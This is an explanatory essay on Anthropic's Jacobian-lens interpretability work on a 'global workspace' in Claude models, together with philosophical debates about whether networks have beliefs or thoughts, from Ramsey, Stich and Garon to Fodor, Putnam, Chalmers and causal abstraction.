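This method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It reads an activation vector by taking the vector's dot product with each token's direction and ranking the tokens by the result. The vocabulary has more tokens than the vector has numbers, so the directions overlap, and enough of them could make up any vector. But only about 25 are meaningfully active at a time, so Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive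 weight. The J-space is a case of superposition, limited to contents that a single token can name.

Layer depth is measured from 0 to 100 per cent. In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise. From about 38 to 92 per cent, they show concepts related to the task, including many that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, they show the next token.

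### Swapping a spider for an ant

To swap two concepts, the researchers work out how much of each concept's direction a vector contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the vector is (5.6, 0.8, 2). This vector is the sum of 5 times the spider direction, 1 times the ant direction and a remainder of (0, 0, 2). After the swap, it is the sum of 1 times the spider direction, 5 times the ant direction and the same remainder, which is (4, 4, 2).

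When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-lens at the middle layers, and the model answered 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, so the "spider" direction did not work just by containing a little of the "8" direction.

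Replacing "France" with "China" makes the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that do not match their tokens.

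Directions chosen for their effect on words can be expected to change what a model says. To test whether the model also reasons with them, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over texts that imply each concept. They then split each vector into a part in the J-space, which accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 questions, swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as predicted 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the much larger remainder did so 28 per cent of the time, but only 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's J-space contents fixed. This suggests that contents in the J-space have separable states and specific effects, at least where the swap works.

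### Naming French and writing Spanish

According to global workspace theory, routine processing can go on without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by giving it passages whose language was evident but never stated, then setting it different tasks. They swapped the name of the passage's language for another's at the tokens of the question. The results below are for a Spanish passage and a swap to French.

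| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway, when a French sentence has been inserted | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first three kinds of question changed to match the swap almost every time, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, so the tasks differed in whether the model used it.

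This meets part of the test of independence, because changing the J-space didn't affect the writing. But the swap covered only the question, and the model could still get the cue to write Spanish by attending to the unaltered passage, so the experiment doesn't show that the two abilities had separate sources. The J-space contents may also depend on the same early processing that keeps the text in Spanish, even if that processing doesn't depend on the J-space.

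A second experiment used the number of characters in a line, which the model needs in order to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. For 11 passages, the researchers swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. In one case, when asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46" before the swap and "65" after it. When asked for the first letter of the number, its answer changed from "F" to "S". When it continued the text, it broke the line in the same place as before.

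This unchanged line break is weak evidence by itself. The J-lens showed no numbers while the model was continuing the text, and swapping two numbers that are both absent changes almost nothing. The more important findings are that the model could break lines correctly without the count in the J-space, and that the count appeared there when a question required it.

The clearest separation comes from an experiment that changed Claude's J-space and the rest of its activations separately. When Claude was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" became much stronger in its J-space, but the instruction hardly changed a measure of how much the rest of its activations resembled those for real Python. Real examples changed this measure by three to six standard deviations, across four such properties with 24 texts each. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly affected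 the equivalent measure for tense, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Claude can therefore have a property's name in mind without processing the text as if it had that property, and vice versa.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space is divided into separate, encapsulated modules. They found one boundary, whereas global workspace theory would predict many.

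### A sum behind a copied sentence

The J-lens can also show content unrelated to the text the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting that "hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. In the last layers it changed to "edly", the rest of the word. When they asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits instead, its J-space contained "orange" and "lemon" at the same token.

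The model can therefore work on one task while writing out another in the same forward pass. However, the separate process that computes the sum is very short, like the parallel paths for 36 + 59. It runs through some of the layers at one position, and these experiments do not show whether a later position continues the calculation or starts it again.

The instruction to concentrate may also matter less than it seems. Mentioning the fruit or the sum in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to think about it. Telling the model not to think about the concept did little to keep it out, while saying that the concept was irrelevant worked better.

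When Sonnet was told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying, its J-space contained both "bridge" and "damn". Across 40 such concepts, "damn" appeared in 82 per cent of trials, and words beginning with "fail" in 93 per cent. In the base model, before it was trained as an assistant, the figures were 30 and 17 per cent. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model was registering its own failure. They add that the words could be a response to the instruction itself, and the experiment does not rule this out.

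### Removing the most active directions

In a broader intervention, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. To avoid deleting words the model was about to output, they kept the directions for any tokens among the model's ten most likely next tokens. With the wide band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero, although the model still wrote fluently.

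They then tested the model on 14 tasks. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, finding answers in a passage, and picking the odd one out. It fell sharply on analogies, translation, summaries, writing sonnets and decoding a simple cipher, where Sonnet did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. On school maths problems, performance fell less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the text held results that would otherwise have had to be in the J-space.

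Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a difference between automatic and flexible processing. But most of the tasks the model still did well on after the removal offer the answer in some form, such as a list of options or a passage to search, while most of those it did worse on require it to produce new content. Trivia questions were among the tasks it did worse on, although many of them need only one fact. The researchers also suggest that independence from the J-space could define automatic processing in language models, but then it would be true by definition that the model can still do automatic tasks after the removal.

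Removing the same content at different depths can have different effects. In one experiment, a sentence implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it from the early part of the workspace layers didn't stop the model from naming France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Across 63 such items, the early content seems to have helped the model avoid naming the implied country.

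### How many contents fit

The J-space has limited capacity. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activation vectors by adding J-lens directions until another helped no more than a random direction would. In the workspace layers, this typically took about 25 directions. They never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. Most of what the model represents at any moment is therefore outside the J-space.

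Several directions can belong to one idea, so 25 directions may represent fewer than 25 ideas. To count ideas, the researchers had the model read lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which words ranked in the top 25 in at least one workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read ranked that high, however long the list became. At any single layer, only one or two did.

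The results differed for related words. After reading only "shark", the model had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in its J-space. Once it had read a few words of a list from one category, nearly all 80 words counted as present, including those it had not yet read. When eight animals were followed by colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals. In lists with four blocks of 20 words, each category appeared at the start of its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model holds the category and represents it through the words that belong to it.

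Dehaene and Naccache note that 25 contents would far exceed most estimates of human working memory, which are around three or four items. They suspect the method inflates the number, because several tokens can describe one object or scene. They suggest that the J-space may be best understood as a single "state of mind" with many facets.

This fits the lists of animals well and resembles the room network of Rumelhart and colleagues, which settled on one kitchen with many contents. But parts of a state of mind in this sense can still change separately. Replacing France with China changes the country but not the question about it, so the content reading of a thought still applies within the state.

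A word that leaves the J-space is not necessarily forgotten, since later positions can still retrieve it from the cache. The lists show how much Claude keeps active as it reads, but it may be able to hold more if a task requires it.

### Settling on one reading

If the J-space works like a global workspace, competing contents should not simply mix. Dehaene and Naccache recommended testing this by presenting a stimulus at different strengths and checking whether the J-space switches on suddenly. Gurnee and colleagues later added a related experiment. They replaced the vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries,

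(1 − α) × first country + α × second country

and varied α from 0 to 1, with 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, such as one about a place that somebody's sister has always wanted to visit.

In the early layers, the activations followed the mixture, so a 70:30 mixture put them roughly 70 per cent of the way towards the first country. From about 38 per cent of the model's depth, they were close to one country or the other and switched between them at a certain value of α. Even when the mixture was balanced on average, the model mostly settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest. Hopfield's network also turned a mixture into one of its ingredients, but it needed feedback, whereas Claude uses successive layers.

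The result resembles ignition but has a simpler explanation. The theoretical networks of Hänni and colleagues included layers that remove noise by pushing every value back towards 0 or 1, and such layers would also turn a mixture into one pure content. The activations outside the J-space also settled on one country, though somewhat later and less sharply, so the effect is not confined to the supposed workspace. The sentence also had a place for only one of the two countries, so the model's choice between them does not mean it can have only one content in mind.

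Dehaene and Naccache accept the new result as evidence of an all-or-none transition, but they still list ignition among the features not yet fully demonstrated.

### Three numbers in succession

A calculation with several steps shows how contents follow one another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, which it solved without writing any steps. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 all rose in the J-lens ranking in the early workspace layers. The number 21 reached the top first, at about 71 per cent of the model's depth, and 42 followed about eight percentage points later. The number 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

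The researchers also replaced each number one layer at a time. Replacing 21 changed the answer only at around 71 per cent of the model's depth, replacing 42 did so at around 79 per cent, and replacing 49 did so only in the last few layers. So the model uses each number at about the depth where that number reaches the top of the ranking.

Researchers inserted the number 63 at different steps while Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. When 63 replaced 42, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When 63 replaced 21, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The later steps therefore used the inserted number. The first addition seems to have happened outside the J-space, because swapping the 4 or the 17 there had almost no effect.

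On the content reading, 21, 42 and 49 are three thoughts, but on the episode reading they belong to one short train of thought, because each number comes from the previous one. The steps are also less separate than the list suggests, since all three numbers were already rising in the ranking before 21 reached the top.

### Two mental tasks at once

An appendix to the same paper describes the experiment that comes closest to testing whether Claude can have two trains of thought. While copying a sentence, the model had to concentrate either on two unrelated concepts (citrus fruits and farm animals) or on one concept and the calculation 3² − 2. Gurnee and colleagues took the tokens where one task's content was among the top ten words in the J-lens and measured how often the other task's content was there too. For comparison, they combined readouts from runs in which the model did each task alone.

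| Tasks | Both present in the same run | Separate runs combined |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46 per cent | 53 per cent |
| A concept and a sum | 9 per cent | 29 per cent |

The two concepts appeared together about as often as chance would predict. At "ook", words for fruits and animals alternated in the ranking. The concept and the sum mostly appeared in different places, with fruit at "ook" and the answer to the sum at the next word, "on".

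With the tokens divided between the tasks, most contents still reached the top five somewhere in the sentence about as often as when the model did one task, but the answer to the sum did so less often, in 72 per cent of trials instead of 95 per cent.

Dehaene and Naccache had proposed a test of this kind because people find it hard to do two demanding tasks at once. They describe the result as a moderate loss of performance. However, the model never states the answer to the sum in this experiment, so the drop from 95 to 72 per cent measures only how often the answer was visible in the J-space. The model might sometimes have calculated the answer without it being visible there.

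The two-concept result is hard to reconcile with a strict limit of one content at a time. Fruits and farm animals can both be present at one token, and they seem to have little influence on each other. A direct test of independence would remove the fruits and check whether the animals stayed. However, the sum and the concept interfere with each other, as Petri and colleagues would expect of tasks that share representations, but the experiment does not show what they share.

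### Broadcasting without feedback

According to the theory, the brain's workspace broadcasts its contents through recurrent loops. Gurnee and colleagues found two broadcast routes in Claude that need no loop within a forward pass. The feedforward blocks amplify J-lens directions through the layers, up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A small group of attention heads also copies J-space contents to later positions in the text.

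The researchers tested these heads by turning off the top 1 per cent. At the layers where this had the most effect, 67 per cent of the words in the top 25 stayed there, compared with 86 per cent when they turned off the same number of random heads. The most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

The effect was larger when they added a concept such as "lightning" to the activations at a user's message and later asked the model whether it had noticed an implanted thought. The model normally named the concept in 54 per cent of trials, but in only 9 per cent without those heads. This drop is evidence that content in the J-space can last beyond one token without staying continuously active, because later positions retrieve it from earlier ones.

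Dehaene and Naccache see a key difference between language models and the brain in that the models have almost no self-sustaining recurrent activity. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a model's layers can reproduce a limited number of recurrent steps and that the text it writes lets the process continue. They also point to theories that people hold some items in working memory through temporary changes to synapses instead of continuous firing, a kind of memory that is mathematically related to the attention mechanism in language models.

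The lack of recurrence matters for the episode reading, regardless of what it implies about consciousness, because a human thought can develop over many cycles without being put into words.

### What the lens leaves out

The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens. On a question involving photosynthesis, its closest result was the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried a second method on about 12,700 common words. It averages the activations just before each word would appear and compares them with those for other words. This method worked about equally well for words of up to four tokens, but it sometimes identified the answer without the intermediate steps.

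A more serious limitation for anyone looking for thoughts is that the lens lists concepts without showing how they are related. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model represents spiders as having eight legs. Hinton and colleagues described this binding problem for units that stand for rows and columns. The model may represent these relations in a form the lens cannot read. If so, counting J-lens directions would count the concepts that make up the model's thoughts, not the thoughts themselves.

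It is also unclear whether the first third of the model lacks verbalizable contents. The lens relates every layer to the end of the network by a single average, which may work badly for layers far from the end. The sudden change in the experiment with mixed countries is some evidence for a real boundary, because its main measurement did not use the lens. The researchers also do not know what causes a content to enter the J-space, and they cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

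Gurnee and colleagues drew an attribution graph for the arithmetic problem, with J-lens directions as its nodes. Even on this problem, most of the influence on the answer passed through activations that they could not name with the lens, so the named contents form a partial outline of the calculation.

### Replications and critics

Anthropic commissioned the commentary by Dehaene and Naccache, who exchanged several rounds of questions with the researchers while the paper was still changing. They are not entirely detached reviewers, but they called for tests of ignition and of interference between tasks in their first draft, before they had seen the results. They call the paper a landmark in consciousness research but warn that Claude differs from people in its sense of self and lacks a body and a lasting memory of events.

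The other invited commentators were Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, and a group of four that included Patrick Butlin and Robert Long. Butlin and Long led a 2023 survey of how scientific theories of consciousness might apply to AI. These theories have different implications for the J-space. Under recurrent processing theory, for example, a single forward sweep is never conscious, so a standard transformer would seem not to be conscious, whatever its J-space contained.

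Erik Hoel, a critic of the paper, denies that the J-space is a workspace in the theory's sense, according to AXR Lab's newsletter *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, he also argues that claims about conscious AI can be honest and still be extremely useful to a company that sells it. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), is open to such suspicion because it begins with a comparison to what people are consciously aware of as they read. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't invalidate the swaps, but it is a good reason to want others to replicate them.

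Outsiders have no access to Claude's internal activations, so they have to repeat the experiments on models whose weights are public. Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on such a model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model, and concludes that the paper's results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues have released their code, which makes further tests easier. They studied mainly large commercial models and do not know whether smaller ones have an equally rich J-space, a less reliable one or none.

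## Arguments about whether such talk is meaningful

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude, the model answered questions about China instead. A natural description is that the model had been thinking of France. Some philosophers doubt that words like "belief" and "thought" refer to anything in a distributed network. Others worry that such words apply too easily, because someone using a flexible enough description could find any process in any network.

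### Sixteen sentences about animals

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if a certain kind of network turns out to be the best model of human memory, then there are no beliefs. This conclusion is a form of eliminativism, the view that some category of things people talk about does not exist. Chemists, for example, concluded that there is no phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly released. But a bad theory can also be wrong about things that do exist, such as the planets, which Copernicus showed earlier astronomers had misunderstood. Ramsey and colleagues knew of no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart, and thought it a matter of judgement how different the old and new theories have to be to justify eliminativism.

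The argument starts from an ordinary assumption about beliefs, called propositional modularity. It holds that each belief is a distinct state that has a meaning and can cause other beliefs and actions. For example, Henry can wake up from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on either belief or both, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which he used.

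Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge whether each of 16 sentences was true. Ten were true and six were false. Eight of the input units encoded the subject of a sentence, and the other eight encoded what the sentence said about the subject.

| Sentence | Subject | Predicate | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
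| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | false |
| Fish have eggs (second network only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", which were not among the 16 training sentences. They trained a second network the same way on those 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs".

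Their argument runs as follows.

1. Common sense treats a belief as a distinct state that can be active in one inference and idle in another.
2. No distinct part of the network represents a particular sentence. Each answer uses many weights and hidden units, and each weight helps with many answers.
3. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the information that dogs have fur played a role in a particular answer.
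4. If networks like this are the best account of human belief and memory, nothing in people corresponds to beliefs as common sense describes them.

They did not claim that people's memories work like this network. They pointed out that someone who is sure that beliefs exist could instead conclude that such networks are poor models of the mind.

The second network was meant to make the problem clearer. It differed from the first in many places, but no single difference stored "Fish have eggs". Indefinitely many other networks could also store the information that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues thought these networks would have nothing in common that a science of networks could describe.

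The input codes show that the first network is less thoroughly mixed than this suggests. Only sentences about dogs turn on the seventh and eighth inputs, so the eight weights from those inputs have no effect on answers about cats or fish. Only the word "eggs" turns on the ninth and tenth inputs. Someone could have added "Fish have eggs" to the first network by changing just the eight weights from these two inputs, so that the hidden units responded to it exactly as they do to "Fish have scales". The network would then accept the new sentence, and its answers to the other 16 sentences would stay the same. Resetting the eight weights would undo the change.

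Ramsey and colleagues could fairly reply that this works only because "eggs" has its own input units, while their argument concerns what happens beyond the input layer. But then comparing two separately trained networks proves little, because separate training can produce widespread differences even when a small change to one network would have been enough.

### Distributed but separate

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objected that the third step does not follow from the second, because a belief could be spread over a whole network and still have effects of its own. She compared such a belief to the gene responsible for sickle cell anaemia. The gene has a distinct effect on the body, although the complex of chemical structures that realises it may play no distinct role in biochemistry.

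What a network has stored about one sentence can be separate from what it has stored about another, even when every weight contributes to both answers. One example is a network with two inputs, one output and no hidden units that accepts a sentence if the output is positive. One sentence is coded as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). With weights of (3, 1), the outputs are 4 and 2, so the network accepts both. If the weights change to (1, 3), the outputs are 4 and −2, so the network now rejects the second sentence, but its response to the first is the same as before. This is possible because the response to the first sentence depends only on the sum of the weights, and the response to the second depends only on their difference. It therefore makes sense to ask whether what this network has stored about one sentence affects its answer about the other, and in this case it does not.

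This contradicts the general principle that shared weights make the question meaningless. It does not settle whether the question is meaningful for the network with 16 sentences, where the codes overlap and the hidden units are nonlinear. The effects of a stored sentence may be only partly separable in that network.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, also claimed a concrete counterexample. They took the central idea of Ramsey and colleagues to be that when some units and connections are active, every representation they encode is active too. According to Egan, their network is very simple, yet a single distributed representation in it can come or go without the others. In the network with two weights, the sum and the difference are both distributed and separate, so a representation can have both properties even in a very simple network.

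Smolensky suggested looking for beliefs in this sort of geometric property of the weights as a whole. In the small network, accepting the sentence (1, 1) means that the pair of weights lies on one side of a line. Many different pairs do, so networks that accept the same sentence share this property even when their weights differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who found that networks with different structures developed strongly similar activation patterns when trained on the same task.

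### Stored beliefs and active contents

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether a belief might be an activation pattern. When their network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12). They rejected this proposal because beliefs last, but the network has its pattern for a sentence only while it processes that sentence. People may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it until today. They added that a network has at most one pattern at a time, whereas people have an enormous number of beliefs.

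The point about duration is sound, but the point about number depends on whether one counts patterns or contents, since superposition allows one pattern to have several contents. Even a pattern with hundreds of contents, however, could not hold everything a person believes.

Egan saw no reason to explain standing and occurrent beliefs in the same way. A network's connection strengths and learning history might explain its standing beliefs, which it has all the time, while its current activations explain its occurrent beliefs, which are active in a particular episode. She argued that traditional computer models of the mind need a similar division because they cannot contain a separate data structure for everything a person believes. "A single thought" would normally mean something occurrent, so the argument of Ramsey and colleagues applies less directly to thoughts than to stored beliefs.

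The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to tell which beliefs were active without finding them in the network. On his test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who dials 999 after seeing a car crash would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich (1991), in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replied that the test fails when another belief would have led to the same result. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part in his reasoning.

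Researchers who study language models face the same problem when one component compensates for the removal of another. They can avoid it by holding the compensating component at the value it had in the original run. Suppose that Clouseau reaches his conclusion if either of two signals is on, and that the hotel signal comes on only when the train signal is off. Turning off the train signal alone makes no difference, because the hotel signal replaces it. If the hotel signal is also kept off, Clouseau no longer reaches the conclusion, which shows that the train signal was responsible. But this requires being able to set the two signals separately, so Clark's test works in such cases only if the network has separable states after all.

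The concept swaps in Claude suggest that active contents do have such states, and that these states have specific effects on the model's answers. This is most of what propositional modularity requires, except that "France" is a concept, not something one can believe.

Swaps do not act directly on stored beliefs, because they leave the weights unchanged. In the next conversation, the model will again connect France with Paris. But a swap does provide evidence about how the model uses what it has stored. Claude can name China's capital after the swap only because its weights already connect China with Beijing. That connection was also in the weights during the original run, when the answer was Paris, but it apparently contributed nothing. Stored information can therefore affect the answer in one run and not in another, which is the distinction that Ramsey and colleagues thought their network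 could not support. It is uncertain whether the connection is a separate part of the weights that someone could delete without affecting others. Parameter decomposition addresses that question more directly, but the parts it has found in language models are not individual beliefs.

Stich had meanwhile come to doubt the last step of the original argument. Even if common sense is wrong about many properties of beliefs, beliefs may still exist. Whether they do depends on how many mistakes people can make about something while still referring to it. A strict limit would imply that hardly anything current science describes exists, because most theories contain some errors, while a very loose one would imply that phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Stich concluded that there is no correct theory of reference for such cases, and that eliminativism is very likely neither true nor false. The same could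 apply to thoughts in a language model. Two people might agree on which contents are active, how long they last and how far they influence each other, but disagree about whether to call them thoughts, with no further fact to settle the disagreement.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, argued that a network satisfies many soft constraints rather than following hard rules, so descriptions in terms of rules and symbols fit its behaviour only approximately. He compared these descriptions to classical mechanics, and lower-level descriptions of the network to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics is still useful within limits, so by this analogy talk of thoughts in a network could also be useful without being exact. Ramsey and colleagues thought a better comparison was with caloric, the fluid that physicists once identified with heat and later gave up.

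### Keeping a log of thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These combine a proposition, such as that it is hot outside, with an attitude to it, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence. A central challenge, in his view, is to build a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time, which he calls thought logging. He assesses several current methods as steps towards this goal, including reading the model's written chain of thought and probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read some property from a model's activations.

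A list of concepts gives much less information than such a log. The Jacobian lens might show "hot" and "outside" if a model believed that it was hot outside, but also if it doubted this or had just been asked about it. Swapping concepts can show that a concept affects the answer without revealing the model's attitude to any proposition.

A complete log of when each attitude began and ended would provide much of the evidence needed to count thoughts as episodes, but it would not determine the count by itself. One log might record the belief that spiders have eight legs and ants have six as a single entry, while another might record it as two entries. The logs would differ in substance only if the belief about spiders or the belief about ants could change without the other.

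### Who loves whom

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) raises a further difficulty, arguing that activating the parts of a thought together does not specify how they are combined. The thoughts that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John have the same three parts, so a network that represents them by turning on "John", "loves" and "Mary" represents both in the same way. Hinton and colleagues described this binding problem for dots on a grid, but Fodor and Pylyshyn drew a more general conclusion from it.

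Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that people's abilities come in related groups. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary", for example, also understands "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity and explained it by assuming that the mind represents the parts of a sentence separately and computes its meaning from those parts and their arrangement. A network, by contrast, can learn one of the sentences without the other. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that if a network does learn both, this is an accident of its training and not something that connectionist theory explains.

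Smolensky answered the problem of structure with a method called the tensor product. It gives each role a pattern of its own and multiplies every number in the pattern for a person by every number in the pattern for that person's role. Suppose the patterns are:

- John: (1, 2)
- Mary: (3, 1)
- the one who loves: (1, 1)
- the one who is loved: (1, −1)

The table for John as the one who loves then has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the table for Mary as the one who is loved has the rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). Adding the two tables entry by entry gives the table for the whole thought.

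| Thought | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (4, −2) | (3, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (4, 2) | (3, −1) |

Adding the patterns for John and Mary without roles would give (4, 3) for both thoughts, but with roles the tables differ. To find who loves in the thought that John loves Mary, we multiply each row by the pattern for the one who loves, add up the products and divide by 2. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the pattern for John. Doing the same with the pattern for the one who is loved gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the pattern for Mary. The same arithmetic stored the smells of a rose and a steak in one set of weights, but here the results are activations.

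The method needs many more numbers when thoughts contain other thoughts. If a person's pattern has 100 numbers and a role's has ten, a simple thought, such as that John loves Mary, takes 1,000 numbers. A thought that contains this one, such as that Bill doubts that John loves Mary, takes 10,000, and one more level takes 100,000.

Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the network's units never take on the pattern for John while it represents the thought, so that pattern can't cause anything. In 1993 Chalmers offered a counterexample from his experiments, in which a network learned to transform distributed codes for active sentences into codes for passive ones without first extracting the words. Operations can therefore depend on the structure of a thought even if its parts are present only in combination. He also found a flaw in the form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. As the Stanford entry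 reports it, his complaint was that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to networks that implement a conventional symbolic program and to the brain. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong to assume that connectionists avoid structured representations, because many had tried to build them.

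None of these replies explains why systematicity is so common. The symbolic approach doesn't fully explain it either, since a programmer could write rules that handle "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Both approaches need further assumptions about how the system learns or processes sentences.

Structure also affects how many thoughts a vector can hold. If a network adds the table for "John loves Mary" to the table for "Ann loves Bob", the sum records John and Ann as loving, and Mary and Bob as loved. But it doesn't record who loves whom, because the tables for "John loves Bob" and "Ann loves Mary" have the same sum. To keep the two thoughts apart, the network would need to add a label for each thought or store them in different places, as a transformer can by using different token positions. Detecting "John" and "Mary" as separate contents would not show whether the network had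 kept whole thoughts apart.

### Rocks that run programs

The arguments so far concern whether a network has the states that words like "belief" describe. Hilary Putnam's argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988) raises the opposite problem, that almost everything might have them. Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton (an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them).

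A rock can be described as running an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Over four seconds, the rock goes through four slightly different physical states because its temperature changes and outside forces act on it. If we label the first and third of these A and the other two B, the rock has gone through A, B, A and B, as the automaton requires. Different labels would give A, A, B and B. The same procedure could label a network's successive activation patterns as moves in a game of chess or as two trains of thought. If such a labelling were enough for a network to have a process, counting its processes would be pointless.

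Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a system implements an automaton only if it reliably makes the right transitions, including from states it could have been in but was not. The labels for the rock were chosen after the event to fit what happened, and they don't specify what would have followed if the rock had been warmer.

Chalmers noticed that this condition alone is not quite enough, because a system with a clock and a dial could still satisfy it for any automaton that takes no input. The clock ensures that physical states never repeat, and the dial distinguishes different starting points, so someone could choose labels in advance that fit every possible run. He therefore proposed describing complex systems by automata whose states have several parts. Each part of the abstract state must correspond to a different part of the physical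 system, and the physical transitions must match the automaton's for all combinations of values. A rock may satisfy this for some simple automata, but it is very unlikely to do so for a given complex one.

The test of independence for a separate process makes the same kind of demand.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim. Mark Bishop argued that, over a limited time, every open system implements the series of states that an automaton goes through when it runs a certain program on a certain input. He concluded that computation cannot explain conscious experience. His argument has force if an experience depends only on what actually happens, and it would be strange for unused possibilities to change how something feels. A claim about separate processes is different because it already concerns what would happen under other conditions.

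### Testing an algorithm by exchanging states

Researchers who study neural networks use a more practical version of this requirement, called causal abstraction. They propose an algorithm, map its variables onto the network's activations, and check whether changing the activations has the same effects as changing the matching variables. They usually do this with an interchange test, in which they insert an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. They then compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same exchange.

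Suppose a network has to output 1 only if three inputs, a, b and c, are all 1. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h₂ = c

and its output is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). At least two algorithms could produce these answers. One first computes p, which is 1 if a and b are both 1, and then combines p with c. The other first computes q, which is 1 if b and c are both 1, and then combines q with a. They give the same answer for all eight inputs, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish them.

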